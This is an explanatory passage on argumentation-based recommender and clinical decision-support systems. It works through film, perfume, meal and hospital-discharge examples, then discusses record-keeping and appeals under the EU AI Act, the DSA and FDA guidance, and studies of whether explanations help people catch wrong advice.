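| Root | "Rabiosa" is a good track, so recommend it | Undefeated |
| Attack | It has the same tags as a song Lidia dislikes, so do not recommend it | Defeated |
| Reply | It is by the same artist as "Loba", which Lidia likes, so recommend it | Undefeated |

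The program ranks evidence about artists above evidence about genres, so the reply defeats the attack and the root argument stands. The reply also provides the explanation that Lidia liked another song by Shakira.

### A test on 3,000 film ratings

The music recommender was only a design. Briguez, Budán and colleagues (2014), in *Argument-based mixed recommenders and their application to movie suggestion*, tested a film version on a public collection of ten million ratings. It has four kinds of rule, each with a positive and a negative form. A user may like a film if:

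1. its average rating is above 3.8 stars, the average for the whole collection;
2. it belongs to one of the user's favourite genres;
3. it stars one of the user's favourite actors;
4. it meets both of the last two conditions.

Here the statistical part is itself the first rule. When rules conflict, the fourth has the highest priority and the first has the lowest.

The researchers took 3,000 ratings, each from a different user. They removed each rating from the data in turn and had the program predict whether that user would like the film. Four or five stars counted as liking it.

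| Rules used | Recommended and liked | Recommended but not liked | Correct answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 1,449 | 414 | 2,058 | 0 |
| All four | 1,619 | 441 | 2,204 | 0 |
| Favourite actors | 576 | 57 | 673 | 2,249 |
| Actors and genres together | 129 | 3 | 146 | 2,849 |

Adding the personal rules raised the share of correct answers from 69 to 73 per cent, a statistically significant gain. But the users liked 1,977 of the 3,000 films, so a program that recommended everything would have been right 66 per cent of the time. Briguez and colleagues also ordered the rules after seeing how well each did on these same ratings. The fourth rule alone was almost always right when it recommended a film, but it gave no answer for 95 per cent of the films.

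Each rule has a sentence template for explaining recommendations. For example, a user called Ana learns that the program recommends *Hulk* because the film has one of her favourite actors, Jennifer Connelly, in a lead role and belongs to one of her favourite genres, action. This explanation accurately gives the winning argument but omits any that lost. The omission hardly matters for films, but if a losing argument were a duty, the user would not learn that the program had overridden it.

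### Criteria that change with the situation

The film recommender has one fixed order of rules. Teze, Gottifredi and colleagues (2015), in *Improving argumentation-based recommender systems through context-adaptable selection criteria*, let the user specify which order applies in which circumstances. In their example, a car's computer suggests hotels and can compare arguments by the driver's safety or by the driver's comfort. The driver gives instructions before setting off, and two of the possible ones are:

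- Instruction 1: if the hotel has five stars and is in an area with police officers, use comfort; otherwise use safety.
- Instruction 2: if the area has many thefts and there is a traffic jam, use safety; otherwise, if the hotel has five stars, use comfort; otherwise use safety.

Suppose the car is near a five-star hotel in an area with many thefts, and the program has no record of police officers or a traffic jam. Instruction 1 selects safety, so under the listed rules the program advises against the hotel, whereas Instruction 2 selects comfort, so the program suggests the hotel. A driver would have to read Instruction 2 carefully to notice that it ignores thefts unless there is also a traffic jam.

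The program checks these conditions using only facts and strict rules, so a disputed argument can't change which criterion applies. A missing fact can still change it, because a condition fails if nothing establishes it. The first instruction defaults to safety without data about the police, and the second defaults to comfort without data about traffic. Where harm is possible, an instruction should default to the cautious criterion when information is missing.

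### Learning the rules from likes and dislikes

The systems above rely on people to write the rules. ARES, a perfume recommender from 2025, learns them from examples. Like Baldi and colleagues' care robot, it uses assumption-based argumentation. Felici, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Argumentation-based Explainable Recommender System with ARES*, illustrate the learning with a user who likes a perfume containing rose and dislikes one containing jasmine:

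1. The program starts with a rule that covers only the perfume the user likes.
2. It generalises the rule to "the user likes perfumes with a floral ingredient".
3. This rule also covers the perfume the user dislikes, so the program adds the assumption that the ingredient is not an exception.
4. It records jasmine as an exception.

The user can also contest a recommendation. If ARES suggests a perfume because the user likes oriental scents, and the user replies that they dislike amber, the program keeps the general rule and adds amber as an exception. GRACE's advisor corrected the therapy assistant in a similar way, but that correction concerned what the assistant ought to do rather than what someone likes.

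ARES's arguments can show why a perfume suits the user, but not why it ranked above another. ARES first filters the perfumes by the user's requests, such as a season or an intensity. Half of the final score then depends on how many learned rules support a perfume, and the other half on ratings, matching features and similar measures. A language model turns the argument into ordinary prose. Felici and colleagues say that working from the formal reasoning prevents the model from inventing explanations. But in Huang and Deng's tests, models sometimes reversed a solver's result, which suggests that somebody should still check the wording.

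To test ARES, Felici and colleagues removed one perfume from each user's profile and checked whether the program put it among its top five suggestions. It did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for four standard methods that rely on similarities between users. Its errors in predicting ratings were comparable with theirs. Missing nearly three times as many of the removed perfumes is a large loss, though the researchers conclude that ARES does not sacrifice too much performance. They also simulated repeated feedback from one user, and ARES's error settled at a lower level than that of one of the standard methods.

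### From preferences to duties

Most of these systems use arguments to predict what the user will like. "Lidia likes Shakira" supports such a prediction but doesn't express a duty. The hotel example comes closer to expressing one because it includes safety, but the driver still decides when safety matters.

A programmer could use the logic unchanged for duties, replacing "the user dislikes this genre" with "this meal would harm the user". But the film results don't apply to duties, because no hidden rating can show that health should have prevailed over choice.

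Three lines of work do bring in duties. The first concerns nutrition coaches, programs that suggest food and try to persuade people to eat it. *Ethical and legal considerations for nutrition virtual coaches* (Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommendations based on taste can conflict with dietary advice, health goals and sustainability. The paper does not test a coach, but it proposes checking suggestions against official sources, such as the Nutri-Score label, to avoid endangering users' health. It adds that a coach should tell users from the start that it is trying to persuade them, and that developers could give it a list of forbidden premises, based on moral or legal rules. Such a list might stop a coach from telling someone that they will be lonely if they stay overweight, even if that argument would persuade them.

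The second approach adds a separate ethical filter to an ordinary recommender. Milano and colleagues describe two versions. Souali and colleagues proposed a filter that removes unsuitable items using a database of a region's accepted cultural norms, and Tang and Winoto proposed one that each user can adjust. A regional filter imposes the majority's norms on people who don't share them, and a government could use one to hide political content. An adjustable filter avoids these problems but leaves users to protect themselves, and those who understand the settings best will get the most protection.

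The third approach applies moral values to whole systems instead of items. Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, imagine a job platform choosing between three recommender systems. They compare the systems on privacy, fairness and performance. Privacy depends partly on how many kinds of data a system uses, and fairness partly on whether it gives favourable recommendations to different groups at similar rates. The rules are in answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. The reported rankings change with the priorities:

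| Priorities | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three values equal | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Fairness first, then privacy, then performance | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Fairness and privacy above performance | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Fairness and performance above privacy | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

In the second row, Systems 2 and 3 share second place. This is surprising, because they tie on fairness and System 3 does better on privacy, the next value in the order. Under the printed definition, however, a lower-ranked value can never break a tie in a higher-ranked one, so privacy has no effect when fairness is ranked first. Taheri and colleagues could fix this by requiring a strict preference at the deciding level. Even then, the platform would only have chosen a recommender, which might still make a harmful recommendation to a particular user.

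### A meal recommendation worked through

The tree of arguments can weigh duties against one another for each item, which none of these three approaches does. The following example takes only its method of building and marking the tree from the music and film recommenders. The user, dishes, figures, rules and priorities are invented.

Ravi uses a meal app. He is allergic to peanuts and, on his doctor's advice, has set himself a limit of 2 grams of salt per meal. Tonight he asks for something with beef. The statistical method proposes five dishes:

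| Dish | Predicted rating (out of 5) | Salt | Emissions | Peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef ramen | 4.8 | 5.0 g | High | No |
| Chicken satay | 4.6 | 1.5 g | Low | Yes |
| Beef stew | 4.4 | 1.2 g | High | No |
| Lentil curry | 3.9 | 1.4 g | Low | No |
| Miso noodles | 3.6 | 4.5 g | Low | No |

A strict rule says never to recommend a dish containing something the user is allergic to. The other four rules are defeasible:

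- *Harm*: if a dish exceeds the user's salt limit, do not recommend it.
- *Choice*: if the user has asked for this kind of dish, recommend it.
- *Sustainability*: if a dish has high emissions, do not recommend it.
- *Liking*: if the predicted rating is at least 3.5, recommend the dish.

The rules are in order of priority, with Harm at the top. The first three express duties, while Liking is only a prediction. For the beef stew, the program reasons as follows:

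1. Liking supports recommending the stew, so this argument goes at the root.
2. Sustainability attacks Liking and has higher priority, so it defeats it unless something replies.
3. Choice attacks Sustainability and has higher priority, because Ravi asked for beef.
4. Nothing defeats Choice. The stew is within the salt limit, so Harm doesn't apply.
5. Choice is therefore undefeated, Sustainability is defeated, and Liking at the root is undefeated. The program recommends the stew.

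The ramen fails because Harm defeats both Liking and Choice, and the miso noodles fail because Harm defeats Liking. The strict rule excludes the satay. Nothing opposes the curry, so the program also recommends it. If Ravi had not asked for beef, Sustainability would have defeated Liking unopposed, and the program would have recommended only the curry.

If a template reported only the prevailing argument, Ravi would read, "We suggest the stew because you asked for beef." A better template would add that the stew has high emissions and the curry has lower ones. The overridden duty would then still have some effect, as Ross thought it should.

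### Filtering, re-ranking and reasoning

The app could also apply the same duties by filtering or re-ranking. A filter removes every dish that breaks a rule, while re-ranking keeps all the dishes but changes their scores. Suppose re-ranking adds 1 point if Ravi asked for that kind of dish, subtracts 1 for high emissions, and subtracts 2 for breaking the salt limit or containing peanuts. These numbers are also made up.

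| Method | What Ravi sees, in order |
|---|---|
| Filter on allergy, salt and emissions | Lentil curry |
| Re-ranking | Beef stew (4.4), lentil curry (3.9), beef ramen (2.8), chicken satay (2.6), miso noodles (1.6) |
| Reasoning with arguments | Beef stew, lentil curry |

The filter is fast and easy to verify, since a program can prove that no dish with peanuts gets through. But it treats every duty as absolute, so when Ravi asks for beef, he gets only lentils. Removing emissions from the filter brings back the stew, but then sustainability has no influence on the recommendations.

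Re-ranking puts the same two dishes on top as reasoning does, and it can account for how far a dish is over the limit. It can also adjust whole lists, for example by putting the second café first for half of the users. But the satay stays on Ravi's list, and a larger penalty would only move it further down. The points also need the same justification as any other weights.

The app uses reasoning to exclude the dangerous dishes, give Ravi the beef he asked for, and record why. The reasoning does not rank the two remaining dishes, so the app has to use the predicted ratings. It also evaluates one dish at a time, so it cannot divide customers fairly between suppliers.

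A sensible app would therefore use all three. A filter would enforce the few prohibitions that allow no exceptions, reasoning would settle conflicts among the remaining candidates, and re-ranking would order the survivors. The app would need to record what happened at each stage, because otherwise its explanation would have the same gap as that of ARES. (The law in some places already requires platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria.)

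### What the short list leaves out

Reasoning about every item takes too long. The film program took about two seconds to answer a query about one user and one film. At that speed, checking all 10,681 films for one user would take almost six hours, and checking 100 candidates would take more than three minutes. ARES took about nine seconds to learn one user's rules, so learning them for a million users would take 106 days of computing. Faster computers, parallel processing and computing answers in advance would all help, so speed alone is not a decisive objection.

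The need for a short list is a more serious problem. If the statistical method passes on only the 100 dishes that Ravi is most likely to enjoy, and he has always eaten beef, the lentil curry might rank 400th. The software would then have nothing better to recommend under the sustainability rules. Every derivation would pass a machine check, even though the statistical method had already excluded the curry without considering any duty. Developers could reserve places on the list for dishes that do well on each duty, but they would have to justify the number of places.

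### Missing facts about the user

Once the film program used the average rating, it could always give an answer, even for a user it had little data on. This is reasonable for films but dangerous for food allergies. Most people can eat peanuts, so a program that used the average would recommend peanut dishes such as satay to a new user who hadn't mentioned an allergy.

Ravi's app has the same weakness, because its strict rule applies only if his allergy is on record. A safer rule would require the app to ask about allergies before it recommends any dish containing a common allergen. An "undecided" result is useful here because the app can respond by asking a question, whereas a score always ranks the dish.

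Even if the app has complete data about Ravi, he may be ordering for a guest. The app may then hide a satay the guest could safely eat, or recommend a dish that would make the guest ill. Asking for more information also conflicts with privacy. As Milano and colleagues point out, a user's filter settings can themselves reveal something sensitive. A salt limit suggests a medical condition, and a ban on pork may suggest a religion. This is a reason for the app to ask only for facts that could change its advice.

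### Whether the app should overrule the user

Ravi would probably enjoy the ramen most, and it contains the beef he asked for, so critics could call the app paternalistic for not recommending it. If doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of a transfusion, it seems odd for an app to overrule someone about what to eat.

One reply is that the app is following Ravi's own goal. Calvaresi and colleagues argue that people who choose an app openly devoted to health and the environment can be presumed to share those goals. They describe nutrition coaches as nudges, which influence choices without removing options. This reply works for the salt limit, which Ravi set, but less well for emissions if he downloaded the app only to manage his blood pressure. It also doesn't settle which of his wishes should count. Olson and colleagues' calculus lets a person's later instruction prevail, so tonight's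 request might override a limit he set months ago.

Ravi can still order the ramen if the app leaves it out of its suggestions, but if he sees only suggested dishes, leaving it out has much the same effect as blocking the order. The app could show the ramen when he searches for it by name and state how much salt it contains. If he then orders it, he has made an informed choice, and a further rule could disable Harm for that order.

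Sustainability needs a different defence. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, but emissions harm other people, so the paternalism objection doesn't apply. Ravi could still complain if the app moved beef down the list without telling him, since he would take the ranking as advice about what suits him.

The tests described here don't show how users would respond to these systems. Briguez and colleagues used stored ratings and left a user study of their explanations for later. Felici and colleagues used stored profiles and simulated feedback, and the job platform is a simplified example. According to Calvaresi and colleagues, most research on persuasive health software was still conceptual in 2022, and only a few prototypes operated on a large scale. A field trial of Ravi's app would have to measure whether people ate less salt, how often they overrode the advice, and which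 restaurants lost customers.

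## Records, review and appeal

A user can ignore a meal suggestion, but a patient whom a hospital sends home on a program's advice may want to appeal. Whoever hears the appeal has to reconstruct the advice weeks later. The derivation alone isn't enough for this, because it leaves out where the facts came from and who chose the priorities.

### A record for one discharge

The following case is invented. Mr Hale is 79, lives alone and has had an operation for a broken hip. On Tuesday the ward doctor finds him fit to leave, but he asks to stay until Saturday, when his son returns from abroad. Four patients in the emergency department need a bed. The hospital's program has four defeasible rules about discharge:

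- *Safety*: if a patient needs care that nobody can provide at home, keep the patient in hospital.
- *Fairness*: if a patient is fit to leave and others are waiting for a bed, discharge the patient.
- *Wish*: if a patient asks to stay, keep the patient in hospital.
- *Recovery*: if a patient would recover better at home, discharge the patient.

Safety outranks Fairness, Fairness outranks Wish, and Wish outranks Recovery. A fifth rule, *Remedy*, requires staff who discharge someone against their wishes to explain the decision and telephone the next day.

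| Part of the record | Entry for Mr Hale |
|---|---|
| Facts and their sources | Fit to leave (Dr Osei, ward round). Asks to stay until Saturday (nurse's note). Four people waiting (bed system, 10:00). Carers will visit twice a day from this evening (telephone call to the care agency). Would recover better at home (physiotherapist). |
| Facts not recorded | Whether he can climb the stairs to his flat |
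| Rule set | Version 14, in force since 2 February |
| Deciding priority | Fairness outranks Wish |
| Who set it, and why | The discharge committee, by four votes to one, because patients in the emergency department are usually sicker than patients who are fit to leave. The fifth member wanted an exception for people who live alone. |
| Derivation | Fairness and Recovery support discharge. Wish supports staying. Safety does not apply, because carers will visit. Fairness defeats Wish. |
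| Advice | Discharge today |
| Defeated considerations | His wish to stay. Remedy applies: explain the decision and telephone tomorrow. |
| Human override | Dr Osei kept him until Wednesday, because the agency had not confirmed the visits in writing. |

A reviewer can see from the sources that the advice depends on a single telephone call. The entry for facts not recorded also matters, because a man who can't climb his own stairs may need care that two visits a day don't provide. Mr Hale's son can see from the committee's reasons, which include the dissent, that someone has already made the argument he is likely to make.

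The hospital may be using version 15 of the rules by the time of the appeal, so it has to keep version 14. It also has to keep the program that ran version 14, because different defeasible logics can draw different conclusions from the same rules. The record should give only the number of people waiting, since Mr Hale's son has no right to know who they were.

A program that uses weights needs the same entries, with the deciding weight in place of the priority. METHAD learned its 54 connection weights from training cases, so the entry for "who set it, and why" would be hard to fill in. At best, it could list those cases.

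### Finding the priority that decided the case

In a real rule set with dozens of priorities, the deciding one may not be obvious. A program can find it by reversing the priorities one at a time and deriving the advice again:

| Priority reversed | New advice |
|---|---|
| Safety outranks Fairness | Discharge |
| Fairness outranks Wish | Stay |
| Wish outranks Recovery | Discharge |

The first reversal has no effect because Safety doesn't apply to Mr Hale. The third has no effect because Fairness still defeats Wish. After the second, Wish outranks both rules for discharge, so the program recommends that Mr Hale stay.

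The same test works for facts. Removing the fact that he is fit to leave, that people are waiting or that the carers visit changes the advice, but removing his wish or the physiotherapist's opinion does not. A reviewer with ten minutes should check those three facts and that one priority.

Sometimes no single reversal changes the advice. If Recovery also outranked Wish, either rule for discharge could defeat his wish by itself, so the program would have to reverse both priorities. With 40 priorities there are 40 single reversals and 780 pairs, which a computer can still try quickly.

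### Making an objection

Mr Hale's son could object that the carers never came, which the ward can check by asking the agency. He could object that fairness to strangers should not outweigh his father's wish, which only the committee can decide. Or he could claim that the ward let a similar patient stay last month, and the hospital would need both patients' records to answer him. Separating these objections means he doesn't have to argue about fairness when confirming a missed visit would settle the matter.

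*Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Toni and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for using argumentation in appeals. According to the paper, a contestable system must explain its output in an exchange with the person affected, assess that person's grounds for objecting, and revise its decision process if the objection succeeds. In an argumentation framework, the son's statement that the agency never confirmed the visits would enter as an argument that undermines the premise "carers will visit". If nothing defeats that argument, Safety applies and the program recommends keeping his father in hospital. The son doesn't have to understand the other rules or propose a better set.

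Someone still has to decide which objections to admit. An unattacked argument is always accepted, so a hospital that entered every objection without asking for evidence would lose every appeal. A patient recovering from surgery alone may never object. A right of appeal that depends on patients' energy will mostly serve those with relatives to help them, which is one reason for the hospital to review cases that nobody has appealed.

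### Reviewing the rules as a whole

Suppose the committee adopts the exception that its fifth member wanted, so that Wish outranks Fairness for patients who live alone. Before the hospital starts using version 15, a program should compare it with version 14. The advice depends on whether each of the four rules applies and on whether the patient lives alone, which makes 32 possible situations. The two versions give different advice in four of them:

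| Situation (patient lives alone) | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and Wish apply, Safety does not, and Recovery may or may not (2 situations) | Discharge | Stay |
| Safety and Recovery apply, Wish does not, and Fairness may or may not (2 situations) | Stay | No advice |

The committee intended the first change but not the second, which affects people who have nobody to care for them at home. Nobody had written that Safety outranks Recovery. That ranking followed from three others: Safety over Fairness, Fairness over Wish, and Wish over Recovery. Once the middle one was reversed, it no longer followed. Adding "Safety outranks Recovery" as a separate priority fixes this and leaves only the two intended changes.

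Larger rule sets cover too many situations to list, so the hospital would keep a collection of test cases with agreed answers and run them again after each change. The collection should include past appeals and cases that once exposed an error. When the software's answer to a test case changes, a member of the committee should decide whether the new advice is right before anyone updates the agreed answer. If programmers edit the agreed answers just to make every test pass, the tests will no longer catch errors.

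Overrides are another source of evidence. If doctors reject 30 of 200 discharge recommendations, and 18 of the 30 give unconfirmed carers as the reason, the hospital may need to change what counts as evidence that carers will visit, rather than the priorities. But the number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, reports that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. Rates like these may mean that the advice is poor or that staff have stopped reading it. Staff may also accept whatever appears on the screen, so a very low rate does not establish that the advice is good. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the recommendations that doctors followed.

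A hospital also needs to specify who may change the software's rules. Programmers could correct coding errors by themselves, but the committee would vote on any new priority between duties after reviewing the overrides or appeals that prompted it and a list of the situations it would affect. The committee would record its vote and reasons, set a starting date, and decide whether to reopen earlier cases.

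### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act that are relevant to such records apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I. The discharge program might qualify either way. Annex III includes programs that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential services, including health care.

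A program whose rules are written by hand may still fall under the Act. The recitals exclude software that merely executes rules written by people, but include logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. An annex added in 2026 lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types that conformity assessors may have to examine.

The same amendment postponed the main duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets these dates for the rules on high-risk systems:

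| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public hospital that installed the discharge program in 2026 and did not change its design could therefore have nearly four years to comply.

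Once the duties apply, high-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these records are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article specifies contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A hospital's log could therefore serve the stated purposes fairly well and still omit the priority that sent Mr Hale home. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which could be too short for a slow appeal.

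Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design the system and its instructions so that the hospital can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automatic output, though a doctor can be well aware of this bias and still suffer from it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute and concludes that effective safeguards will depend on further experiments with people and AI systems.

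The most useful provision for Mr Hale is the right to an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* describes a person's right to ask the organisation that took a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose doctor followed a program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device cannot use this right.

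The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them start in December 2027. The right may have little effect before then.

Opinions also differ on what the explanation must contain. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. For Mr Hale, that would have to include the telephone call and the ranking of Fairness above Wish. A contributor to AlgoSoc questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but still expects the article to be useful. It may add something in this case because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by machine, and a doctor made the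 final decision.

### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers recommender systems, comes closer to requiring reasons for priorities. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the Act as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of these systems. The article applies to online platforms, which store and publish other people's content. Ravi's meal app is probably covered if it lists dishes for many restaurants, but not if it recommends its own recipes. The Act also exempts small companies.

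Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Platforms must explain why the user sees certain information, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. Ravi's app would have to disclose that a request for beef counts for more than emissions, and why.

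However, the disclosure is general and doesn't have to state which criterion put the stew on Ravi's screen tonight. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, platforms don't have to describe every parameter either, so they could leave out a rule that rarely matters even if it decided his case.

### Independent review in the United States

American law gives developers a reason to make their software reviewable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

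1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The latest official reading of these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the required inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and validated the method, and showing how the logic applied to the particular patient. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. In one example, a program ranks cancer drugs and gives the clinician the basis of the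 ranking. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the details most relevant to the decision first.

Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that advised on a transfusion for a patient who was bleeding heavily would therefore count as a device, while one that advised on a planned operation might not. Software that advises patients or carers is a device even when the decision is not urgent, so a program for Mrs A.'s daughter would not be exempt.

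The guidance also distinguishes between giving a professional options and issuing a directive. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. When duties conflict, two options are usually defensible, so a program that printed only "discharge today" would fit this policy poorly. A safer design would show both options with the arguments for each.

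Of these provisions, the FDA's guidance covers the most information about an individual patient, but it only recommends providing that information, and only for software that seeks the exemption. None of the provisions specifically requires a record of the duties that were overridden.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

A complete record is no use if the doctor does not read it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice, with mostly discouraging results.

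*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) provides the best evidence from hospital medicine. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with a diagnosis from an ordinary AI model, and others with one from a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

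| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points that the biased model cost, and this difference was not statistically significant.

Written explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. They were more likely to accept the system's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

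These explanations supported one answer. Argumentation can show both sides, and the results are better when it does. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to difficult questions about a long story they could not read in full. In one condition, two human experts who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. In the other, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one expert.

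*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2024) found a similar but smaller benefit in a study of 80 people checking factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. Explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but people who read them still did no better than people using a search engine.

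How a record presents its reasons also matters. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) gave 204 people short arguments about divisive topics, some of them logically flawed. People recognised the flawed ones more often when the system turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. For Mr Hale's doctor, the question "Has the agency confirmed that carers will come tonight?" may therefore work better than the statement "Safety does not apply, because carers will visit."

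Another method is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrate in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by staff ratings might well reject the safest version.

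One argument for readable records is that people skip explanations partly because checking them takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. People relied less on wrong advice when checking the explanation took little effort compared with solving the maze themselves. They also relied less on it when a correct answer earned them more money. This favours putting the deciding priority and the decisive facts at the top of the record, with the full derivation underneath.

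None of these experiments used a derivation over conflicting duties, and in all of them the researchers knew the right answer. There may be no agreed answer on whether Mr Hale should have stayed, and so no way to mark a doctor's answer as right or wrong. A hospital could still test its reviewers by planting errors in copies of old records, such as a priority that contradicts the committee's vote or a carer's visit with no source. It could then count how many errors the reviewers found, without first settling what fairness requires.
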